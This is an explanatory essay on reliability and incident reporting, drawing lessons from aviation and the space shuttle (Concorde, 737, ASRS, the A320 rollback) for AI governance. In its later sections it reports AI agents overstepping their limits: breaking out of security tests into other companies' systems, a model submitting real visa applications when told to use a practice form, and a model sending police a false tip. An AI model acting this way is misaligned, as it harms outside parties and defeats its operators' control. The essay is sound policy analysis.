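Downer also says that Concorde made about 50,000 flights, while Boeing 737s made 232 million over the same period. Neither number agrees with Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004), which counts 429.9 million flights by all large commercial jets, except Soviet-built ones, from 1959 to 2003. On Downer's figure, 737s would have made more than half of those flights. The summary also gives each type's hull losses (aircraft destroyed or too badly damaged to be worth repairing) and its loss rate per million flights.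 Dividing the number of losses by the rate gives about 88,000 flights for Concorde and about 100 million for the two older generations of 737. This method can't count flights by the third generation, which was still fairly new and had lost no aircraft.

Downer's argument still holds after the correction. Concorde flew about a thousandth as often as the 737, and its loss rate of 11.36 per million flights was the highest of any aircraft type that Boeing listed separately. The rate was 1.65 for all jets and 0.37 for the second generation of 737.

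One crash is weak evidence, though. In 88,000 flights, an aircraft with the average jet's loss rate would have had about a 14% chance of at least one loss, and one as reliable as the second-generation 737 about a 3% chance. So Concorde was probably less safe than the 737, but it may have been no worse than the average jet of the period. Before the crash, regulators could not have determined from its clean record whether it was as safe as the 737 or only as safe as the average jet.

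### Was it really the design?

The 737 appears to have become much safer through small changes from one version to the next. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the first generation had 1.76 hull losses per million flights, the second 0.88 and the third 0.16.

But much else improved over those decades, including pilot training and air traffic control, and most accidents don't start with a fault in the aircraft. According to Boeing, investigators settled on a primary cause for 136 hull losses between 1994 and 2003. They blamed the flight crew for 84 and the aircraft for 19, so preventing all 19 would have cut the total by only a seventh. The categories overlap, because engineers can also design against crew errors, for example by adding a warning that the ground is close. Even so, design stability can explain only part of the airline record.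 Downer's theory is about the reliability of machines, while the statistics people quote in debates about AI also depend on pilots, controllers and weather forecasters.

A harder problem for Downer is deciding which changes count as small. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers considered composites a radical innovation. Downer answers that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. He may be right, but if every successful change counts as small and every failure as radical, no accident record could prove the theory wrong. A fair test would sort designs into stable and radical ones before looking at how often they crashed.

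The Boeing 787, an airliner built largely from composites, would be a good candidate for such a test. Boeing's 2026 count shows no hull losses for it, but the count excludes Air India Flight 171, a 787 that crashed in 2025, because the group that classifies accidents still listed the cause as undetermined.

### The shuttle's risk moved in steps

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts estimated how dangerous each stage of it had been. They took their latest risk model, which included what they had learned from thirty years of flights and two disasters, and adjusted it to match the shuttle as it was at earlier dates.

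The first flights were far riskier than anyone at NASA had claimed. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports an estimate of 1 in 12 for the risk of losing the crew on the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites slightly different figures from the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 by early 2011, shortly before the last flight. By either set of figures, even the engineers who had put the risk at 1 in 100 had underestimated it about tenfold for the early flights.

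Hamlin (2011) reports in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the shuttle barely got safer over its first 25 flights, because NASA did not deal with the main sources of risk. Engineers often expect a new machine to improve steadily as they find and fix its faults, but the shuttle's large improvements came only after Challenger and Columbia had exposed those sources. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the changes after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and those after Columbia by about 35%.

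In 1998, the shuttle's risk jumped by about 80% because NASA had to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external tank, and with the new process, debris struck the orbiter much more often. Everyone involved could have considered the change small, and it followed dozens of successful flights with the old foam. An analysis from that year put the risk at 1 in 234.

These estimates come from people who already knew which parts had failed, so they may be too pessimistic about the early years. By Florida Today's figures, NASA should have expected to lose between two and three shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. On those figures, the chance of losing no more than one was about 25%, so NASA may just have been a little lucky. The chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7%.

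The shuttle kept roughly the same design for thirty years, but it made few flights, and even those differed considerably from one another. NASA's *Suddenly, Tomorrow Came*, a history of the Johnson Space Center, calls each flight unique. NASA also failed to learn from some of the experience it had, as the story of the O-rings shows. An airline industry with the same habits would at least have had other carriers and aircraft to learn from, while NASA had only a handful of orbiters.

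### Building part by part or all at once

Feynman found another reason the shuttle was hard to improve. Engineers usually develop an aircraft engine from the bottom up. They study the materials, then design and test individual components such as bearings, and only then assemble an engine. They find most faults early, when they are cheap to fix. If the finished engine fails, they know its parts well enough to work out why.

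Engineers designed and assembled the shuttle's main engine all at once, with relatively little study of its materials and components. When blades in a turbopump cracked, the cause might have been the metal, the oxygen around it, the heat of starting and stopping, or vibration at certain speeds. To find out, engineers had to run complete engines, at great expense and with the risk of destroying one. Even when they understood a fault, a simple fix such as reshaping one housing could require redesigning the whole engine.

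The shuttle's main engine was supposed to last 55 missions. In practice, the fuel turbopump needed replacing after the equivalent of three or four missions, and the oxygen turbopump after five or six.

The engineers learned about the shuttle's main engine by running it on test stands, where a failure killed nobody, although designing the engine as a whole had made this learning slow and expensive. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds might bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so even one surprise in 250,000 seconds meant a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

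### A margin for the unknown

Downer treats the reliability of a new design as unknowable, but NASA's risk analysts have tried to estimate how far off their predictions tend to be. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that new rockets fail more often than predicted because the models describe a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have removed many of its faults. Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for dangers that nobody has discovered or taken seriously yet. They compared the total early risk of several systems with the part that came from causes already understood.

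| System | Early risk, as a multiple of the risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 (compared with an early official prediction) |
| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

This partly answers Downer. A prediction that is wrong by a factor of five is still useful to someone deciding whether to build an escape system, and analysts can correct it by multiplying by five. But the systems in the table differ by a factor of ten, so choosing a multiplier means choosing a reference class again.

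Delta did best because its designers started from an earlier rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Thor's flights had exposed most of the unexpected problems before Delta first flew. The designers kept the basic design and replaced the components that had proved unreliable.

### How much of the record does a new AI model inherit?

AI developers have service experience on a scale that no airline can match, but they change their designs often. Boeing's list of accidents for 2025 includes a 46-year-old 727 cargo plane whose landing gear failed. Engineers can use what they learn about an aircraft like that for decades, but a new AI model may replace the old one within months. If a developer takes half a year to discover that a model's advice has harmed people and to work out why the model gave it, the lesson may be about a model that nobody uses any more.

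Developers also build each model all at once, even more so than engineers did with the shuttle's engine. Training adjusts a model's numbers together. Nobody designs a separate part for giving medical advice or deciding whether to delete a file, so there is no such part to test before assembling the rest. A correction aimed at one kind of behaviour can change others. The software around the model is more like an aircraft engine, because engineers can build its filters, permission checks and logs separately and keep them when the model changes.

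Suppose a model has had a billion conversations without a certain kind of catastrophe. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the catastrophe's rate is 3 per billion. Its developer now trains a replacement, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that training has introduced a fault that causes the catastrophe once in a million conversations. That possibility alone adds 50 per billion to the replacement's expected rate, and it would add just as much if the old model had had 10 billion conversations without the catastrophe. Once the old record is long enough, almost all of the replacement's remaining risk comes from what training might have changed.

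A new AI model can build its own safety record much faster than a new airliner can. At 62 billion conversations a year, users would have three million conversations in under half an hour, enough to expose a one-in-a-million fault with 95% probability. Finding a one-in-a-billion fault would take about 18 days. A developer might therefore be able to change its designs much more often than an aircraft manufacturer can, as long as someone notices the failures promptly and they are not too severe to learn from.

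A new AI model needs its own safety tests, even if its predecessor was good. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of what it found in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The version number suggests a modest revision, much as a new variant of the 737 does.

### What the developer keeps

But OpenAI's tests worked, at least in this case, and a developer keeps its tests when it discards a model. It also keeps its monitoring systems, training methods and staff, who remember what went wrong before. Perhaps these are the equivalent of the stable airframe, and the model is more like one aircraft off the production line.

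There is some evidence for this from spaceflight. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, reviewed more than fifty failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems. It found that human mistakes were behind most of them, and that the kinds of mistake did not depend on the type of system or change over time. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong value in the rocket's flight software. The people checking the software missed the error, the tests used default values instead of the real ones, and staff at the launch site noticed something odd but did not follow it up. An AI company could learn from these mistakes without knowing anything about rockets. The review relies heavily on the judgment of its authors, two of whom had spent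 their careers running launch programmes, so it is better evidence that such mistakes are common than of their exact frequency.

The history of new designs is less encouraging. NASA built the shuttle with the staff and experience that had landed six crews on the Moon, but its first flight still carried a risk of about 1 in 12. Concorde's makers worked in an industry that had been learning from jet accidents since the Comet. Both groups had good methods and long experience, but their designs were different enough to fail in ways they had not seen before. Delta's designers, who kept most of their existing rocket, did better.

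Downer's distinction between improving a system and predicting its reliability applies to AI models too. Suppose a developer has saved 10,000 conversations in which its earlier models went badly wrong, and tests each new model on them. This will probably make the new model safer, because it catches old faults that have come back, but the developer can't use the results to predict how often the model will fail in other ways. Similarly, a test based on the Comet would catch another airliner with square windows, but it would not have detected the problem with Concorde's engine housings.

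A developer could still judge its methods by their record across releases. Before each release, its staff could write down which behaviours they expect to improve, which they expect to get worse, and how often they expect each serious failure to occur. A few months later, they could compare those forecasts with what happened. After 20 releases, they would have tested 20 times how well they can predict a new model's behaviour.

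## Confidential incident reporting in aviation and in AI

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so, and the aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators discovered that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach at the same spot and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

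NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to the TWA crash. People report errors and near misses like the United crew's to a trusted body, which hides their identities and publishes the lessons. Other airlines could have learned everything they learned from the crash from the United flight instead, without anyone dying.

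### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975, with a form that promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But pilots who used it were still reporting themselves to the agency that could suspend their certificates. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, the American association of private pilots and aircraft owners, quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program." The FAA asked NASA, which studies aviation but cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA began on 15 April 1976, with money from the FAA.

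Anyone can file a report. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed a little over half of the 8,846 reports from February 2026, and the rest came from private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and others.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protections. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. According to the FAA, nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA took over the system.

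The FAA might still learn of a pilot's mistake in some other way, for example from a controller. The pilot can then produce the strip. The FAA may record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
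- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. NASA leaves the names on those reports. The scheme therefore protects people who make honest mistakes that don't lead to an accident.

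In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes a mistake he reported to NASA. While flying in California, he clipped a corner of the restricted airspace around a busy airport. A controller had told him to remain clear of it, but another radio call drowned out part of the message and he thought he had been cleared to enter. Nothing happened, but he says he reported it because the same confusion could have killed someone on another day, and because NASA offered "a credible place to tell the truth."

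### One report and its result

In 2023, someone reported a problem with the charts for Gipper, a radio beacon in the area that controllers in Chicago handle. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the case among the program's successes and explains how the program handles every report.

NASA records the date and time each report arrives, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they combine reports of the same event into one record. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter, but only before NASA returns the identification strip. Analysts then classify the reports that deserve closer study, remove identifying details and check the coding. After that, they add the record to a public database and destroy the original report.

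If a report points to a danger that should be fixed, the analysts also alert whoever has the authority to fix it. For Gipper, they sent the FAA the less urgent kind of notice. The FAA's charting office found that one of its published charts and the chart its controllers used showed different directions for the holding pattern, the oval that aircraft fly while they wait. A pilot and a controller could each have followed a chart correctly and expected the aircraft to be in different places. The office told the Chicago controllers and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023.

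NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, about one for every 280 reports. It also publishes *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin that retells selected incidents and gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. ASRS has contributed to regulations, including the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bars crews from unnecessary tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that it cannot measure the system's benefits exactly, because nobody can count accidents that did not happen.

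### Why two million reports give no failure rate

The number of confidential reports filed each month grew about 22-fold between the early days of reporting and 2023, while flying became much safer. In 2020 the annual total fell by 39%, mainly because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. Neither change is a good measure of how often crews make mistakes.

The number of reports depends on the number of flights, the error rate and the share of errors that people report. Suppose pilots file 100 reports in a year about lining up with the wrong runway. There were 200 of these errors if pilots reported half of them, and 5,000 if they reported 2%. If a publicity campaign then raises the share from 2% to 4%, the number of reports will double with no change in the number of errors.

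People also have more reason to report some errors than others. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may have broken a rule and wants the protection that reporting offers, while a pilot who was merely tired has less to gain. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) found that altitude deviations and aircraft flying too close together made up about 32% of the voluntary reports it reviewed in each of three years. It considers this trend statistically reliable because there are hundreds of reports a year, but a large sample does not correct for bias in who chooses to file. ACSF concludes that the data can show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet be used to measure how much the risk has changed.

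None of this mattered for the Gipper charts. One report was enough, because the FAA could check whether the charts disagreed. NASA does not verify the reports in its database, but that didn't matter either, because a report suggests where to look, and the people responsible for the chart, the runway or the aircraft then find out whether the report is right.

Airlines use flight-data monitoring to measure how often problems occur. As Higgins explains, recorders collect thousands of data points on every flight, and analysts study them even when nothing has gone wrong. If an airline makes 100,000 flights and its recorders show 400 landing approaches that were too fast, the rate is 4 per 1,000, regardless of how many the pilots report. If the pilots filed 20 reports about fast approaches, the airline also learns that they report about one in twenty. But a recorder would show only that Accascina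 had entered the wrong airspace, not why he had done so, which his report explained.

Accident investigators work whether or not anyone volunteers a report. The NTSB's investigation of the TWA crash revealed the United near miss. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team looks for hazards in both the reports and the flight data. Its members agreed early on not to compete on safety, so an airline can admit to a problem without worrying that a rival will use it in an advertisement.

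### AI databases without an investigator

The AI Incident Database was an early attempt to copy aviation's incident reporting. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Volunteers and editors had assembled them mostly from news stories, which rarely explain what went wrong technically. Since 2023 the editors have also looked for public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases lack logs of what an agent did and details of the system and the tools it used. Developers and the companies that deploy their models hold those records.

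Richards and colleagues describe a researcher who identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture, after the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. He could do so because the crash was a transport accident, so official investigators had examined it and published their findings, whereas most AI incidents have no such investigator.

### AI's reporting schemes in late 2026

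Newer schemes would collect reports from the people and companies who know more. Most are incomplete.

| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Member organizations, to a shared exchange | Draft, out for comment since August |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone, to the organizations a flaw concerns | Demonstration version |
| EU AI Act | Developers, to EU authorities | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models |
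| California's SB 53 | Developers, to the state | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers, to a new state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US federal process | Developers, to federal agencies | Officials are still designing it |

Among AI incident-reporting schemes, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) most openly follows ASRS. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published the draft on 4 August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of security tests and into other companies' systems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft as a request for comments. The announcement gave no launch date, and nobody could yet file a report.

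Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the proposal's main terms. Members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission, even if they believed the agent was in a simulation. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. Members would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish preliminary facts where appropriate, and 90 days to say what they had done to fix the problem.

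SAFE is less like ASRS than the comparison suggests. ASRS relies on what people write, and NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB. Flight recorder data is used by investigators and in flight-data monitoring. The Linux Foundation, however, describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. SAFE would combine written reports, accident investigation and recorder data. That might work well, but the fifty-year record of ASRS is evidence only for the written reports.

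OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the draft. They are part of a separate agreement with other developers, including Google and Meta, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) could not establish how the companies use that agreement.

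FLARE-AI is a reporting system for outsiders who find flaws in AI. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain that a trick that defeats one company's chatbot often defeats others, yet a researcher who wants to warn a dozen companies may spend a day or more filling in separate forms. FLARE-AI asks at least six questions, produces one report and sends it to everyone affected, though when it launched in July it could deliver reports to only a few organizations. It addresses much the same problem that existed before the TWA crash, when a warning reached only one airline's pilots.

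### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for developers to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause.

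New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that this leaves out much of the risk from agents, which depends on how much freedom they have and which tools they can use. Developers who let others download a model also can't see what it does afterwards, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the other companies involved in deploying it. They add that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

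The US federal process began with visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted during tests. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It sent 20 incomplete applications between May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the department about them in October.

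The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created days earlier, responded that AI companies must disclose and repair such incidents. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this an obligation but stated no penalty for noncompliance. A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The next day, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

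The voluntary practices offer useful definitions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. This can include cases where nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that stops short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions fall outside the definition, because somebody told the agent to take them. The practices also provide channels for sharing reports of incidents and near misses with the government.

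### Who sees the failure?

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes, but AI developers can take months to discover an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026, which Anthropic found in late September and told the police about in early October. SAFE's four-day clock would not shorten the delay before discovery if it starts only when a company discovers an incident.

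An AI developer could use its logs for something like flight-data monitoring, since they can cover every conversation and action. But an airline analyst can look for a speed above a known limit, whereas someone has to decide what a harmful conversation looks like. Outsiders also can't check the logs. Justin Philip Flores, a reader replying to Accascina's essay, pointed out that controllers and military radar operators can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything. He wrote that with AI, the public learned nothing until the companies chose to speak.

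Users can report some failures. Higgins suggests a button in every AI product that would send a report to the company and to a shared safety body. At 62 billion conversations a year, one report per million would bring in 62,000 reports, fewer than NASA's ASRS received in 2023. One per 10,000 would bring in 6.2 million, more than ASRS has received in its history and too many to have two analysts read each one. The button would also miss any failure that no single user can recognize.

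### Who gains from reporting it?

Pilots have a simple reason to report mistakes, because reporting protects them from suspension. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the FAA will learn of a mistake anyway and impose a 60-day suspension. A pilot who stays silent then loses 12 days on average, and filling in a half-hour form removes that risk.

Suppose a developer finds in its logs that an agent entered another company's system, and outsiders have only a 2% chance of noticing. Admitting it publicly would cost the developer $20 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it would cost $40 million. Staying silent would therefore cost $800,000 on average (2% of $40 million), so a company that cared only about money would say nothing. Waiving a fine would not change that decision. The company would report if outsiders had at least a 50% chance of catching it, or if a confidential report cost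 it less than $800,000.

The numbers are invented, and companies also report out of duty or to protect their reputations. But the example shows that legal immunity by itself does little to encourage reporting when nobody else is likely to discover the incident. ASRS works partly because the FAA has other ways to catch pilots who break the rules.

SAFE offers no legal protection. According to Axios, the alliance is counting on security companies' existing habit of sharing information about threats, and an Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback." Hoefer warns that a useful report may state exactly what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which a prosecutor or someone suing the company would also want to read. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the Justice Department announced a task force in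 November to coordinate its AI cases. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news item, reported the same month that the Super Intelligence Force had urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If so, that would be a step towards the FAA's approach, though it would not by itself stop private lawsuits.

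A law can require people to report incidents and also protect those who do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU aviation regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reports with non-punitive treatment of reporters and the removal of their identities, and suggests a similar approach for AI. But the AI Act puts the duty to report on companies, and protecting a company that profits from its product is harder to defend than protecting a mechanic who admits to a mistake.

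The aviation example also supports less immunity than AI companies might want. The FAA's waiver excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and a pilot found in violation within the past five years can't use it. By analogy, a developer might get protection for reporting an agent that nearly escaped from a test, but not for reporting one that broke into another company's systems.

A closer counterpart to ASRS would take reports from employees. A mechanic can write to NASA without an airline's permission, and an engineer who notices something odd in an agent's logs could likewise write to an outside body. Protecting that engineer's identity would be hard because perhaps only five people at one company saw the log, whereas thousands of pilots could have filed any given ASRS report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing written accounts with categories broad enough for many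 reports to fall into each. That would protect identities better but lose the sort of detail that made Accascina's report worth reading.

### Who should receive the reports?

Accascina thinks the comparison between SAFE and ASRS is sound, but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Its members would mostly be companies with a stake in AI, and governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers." Whoever runs such a system decides what counts as an incident and which lessons to publish. He wants public bodies to help make those decisions from the start, but without a veto or access to the confidential reports. He also wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, because people who build AI outside the alliance need them too.

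Flores objected that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity, which lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies, and he asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina replied that at a basic level it would offer a common record, "rather than no system at all." That's a fair defence of SAFE as a way to find hazards, since even a partial record might show three companies making the same mistake in setting up their tests. But the record would be a poor basis for claims that incidents were becoming rarer, because members could make them appear rarer by reporting less.

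The federal government's enforcement role is an obstacle to confidential reporting. Clayton has said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat," but the FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports because pilots would not confide in an agency that could punish them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the agencies behind the voluntary practices, sets technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. It could collect AI incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, if the government kept them from prosecutors, but officials have not said they will.

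### GovAI's proposals

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another. Companies later voluntarily allowed limited investigations of some incidents, which produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

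The brief recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. California's threshold left out a successful break-in, and a similar threshold in 1974 would surely have left out the United flight that missed the mountain. A broader rule still needs a workable definition of a near miss, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting among the questions researchers have yet to settle.

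GovAI also wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. Developers would have to preserve the relevant data, and investigators would need more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible. A company that finds a strange program in its network may not know who sent it, whereas a crashed aircraft has its registration on its tail. To encourage early and candid reports, the brief proposes trying out safe harbors, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of what they disclose. A trial makes sense because nobody yet knows whether companies would report more or would use the protection only for incidents they were about to disclose anyway.

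Finally, GovAI's proposal would require developers to plan how to fix a failure. Someone would check that they did, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. NASA can't make the FAA correct a chart, but it has been able to rely on the FAA, which wants to prevent crashes and doesn't lose customers by admitting that a chart was wrong. An AI developer, by contrast, might have to delay a product to fix a failure.

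## Staged release, rollback and what cannot be undone

An AI developer that finds a fault in a new model can often go back to the old one, which engineers call a rollback. How much a rollback helps depends on three quantities:

- the harm done before anyone notices the fault
- the time it takes to withdraw the faulty version
- the harm that remains after the withdrawal

The sooner staff notice a fault and withdraw the model, the more reversible the release. Suppose a new chatbot model gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 100,000. At 62 billion conversations a year, that is about 1,700 a day. If staff notice after three days and need one more day to withdraw the model, there will have been about 6,800 such conversations. Halving the withdrawal time would prevent about 850 of them, and noticing a day sooner would prevent 1,700. Some users will have ignored the advice and others can still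 put things right, but a few may have suffered irreparable harm.

### Two minutes with no way out

If one of the three main engines failed, a shuttle crew could fly back to Florida, land in Africa or Europe, circle the Earth once before landing, or settle for a lower orbit, depending on when the failure happened. Controllers had ordered one of these procedures on an earlier Challenger flight, in July 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), that was the first time an American crew had carried one out in flight.

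Nobody could shut down the two solid-fuel boosters once they were lit, and they burned for about two minutes. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the shuttle had no way to detect that a booster was about to fail, or to get the orbiter or its crew away from one. Detaching the orbiter normally took 18 seconds. Engineers had written a sequence that took about three, but they found that if the boosters were still firing, the orbiter would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently, probably killing everyone on board.

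The first four shuttle flights carried ejection seats for their two-man crews. An astronaut needed about 15 seconds to recognize the danger, eject and get clear, and anyone who ejected during the climb would have passed through the rocket exhaust. NASA removed the seats once it declared the shuttle operational and wanted to fly larger crews.

Engineers also considered a way to cut the boosters' thrust in an emergency. But the sudden loss of thrust could break the shuttle apart, and strengthening the orbiter to survive it would have added 19,600 pounds. NASA gave up the idea in 1973. When a headquarters official raised it again in 1982, the director of the Johnson Space Center replied that some of the failures it would guard against were "very remote" and that engineers normally covered the rest through analysis and testing. NASA's position was that the boosters must not fail. Brian Perry,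 a flight dynamics officer, told the Los Angeles Times that crews did not train for the first two minutes of flight because there was nothing useful to practise.

No alarm sounded in Challenger's cockpit before the shuttle broke up, and the harm was done before anyone noticed the fault. The commission thought it highly unlikely that any of the escape systems it discussed would have saved the crew. NASA could ground the other three orbiters at once, but it had no earlier, sound version of the booster joint to go back to. Logsdon's *Return to Flight* recounts that the next shuttle flew on 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident.

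### Six thousand airliners in a weekend

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries (NTSB preliminary report, summarized in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*).

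Airbus traced the problem to a computer that helps control the aircraft's pitch, and concluded that a recent software update had made it vulnerable to radiation. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1. Aircraft computers usually run the same calculation on several channels, so that the others can outvote one with an error. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that the update added a function the other channels did not check, but he calls this a guess.

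Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation". SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an analysis from a Belgian space-weather centre, notes that there was no solar particle storm that day and finds a cosmic ray a more plausible cause. The NTSB was still investigating in May 2026.

Airbus alerted the airlines on 28 November without waiting for the answer. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, ordered them to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site. In the worst case Airbus described, the controls could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure. About 6,000 aircraft had the update, some 60% of the A320 family then in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).

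Most of the affected aircraft only needed the previous version of the software, which an engineer could load in the cockpit through a cable. By the next morning, American Airlines had fixed all but four of its 209 affected aircraft. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. On 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

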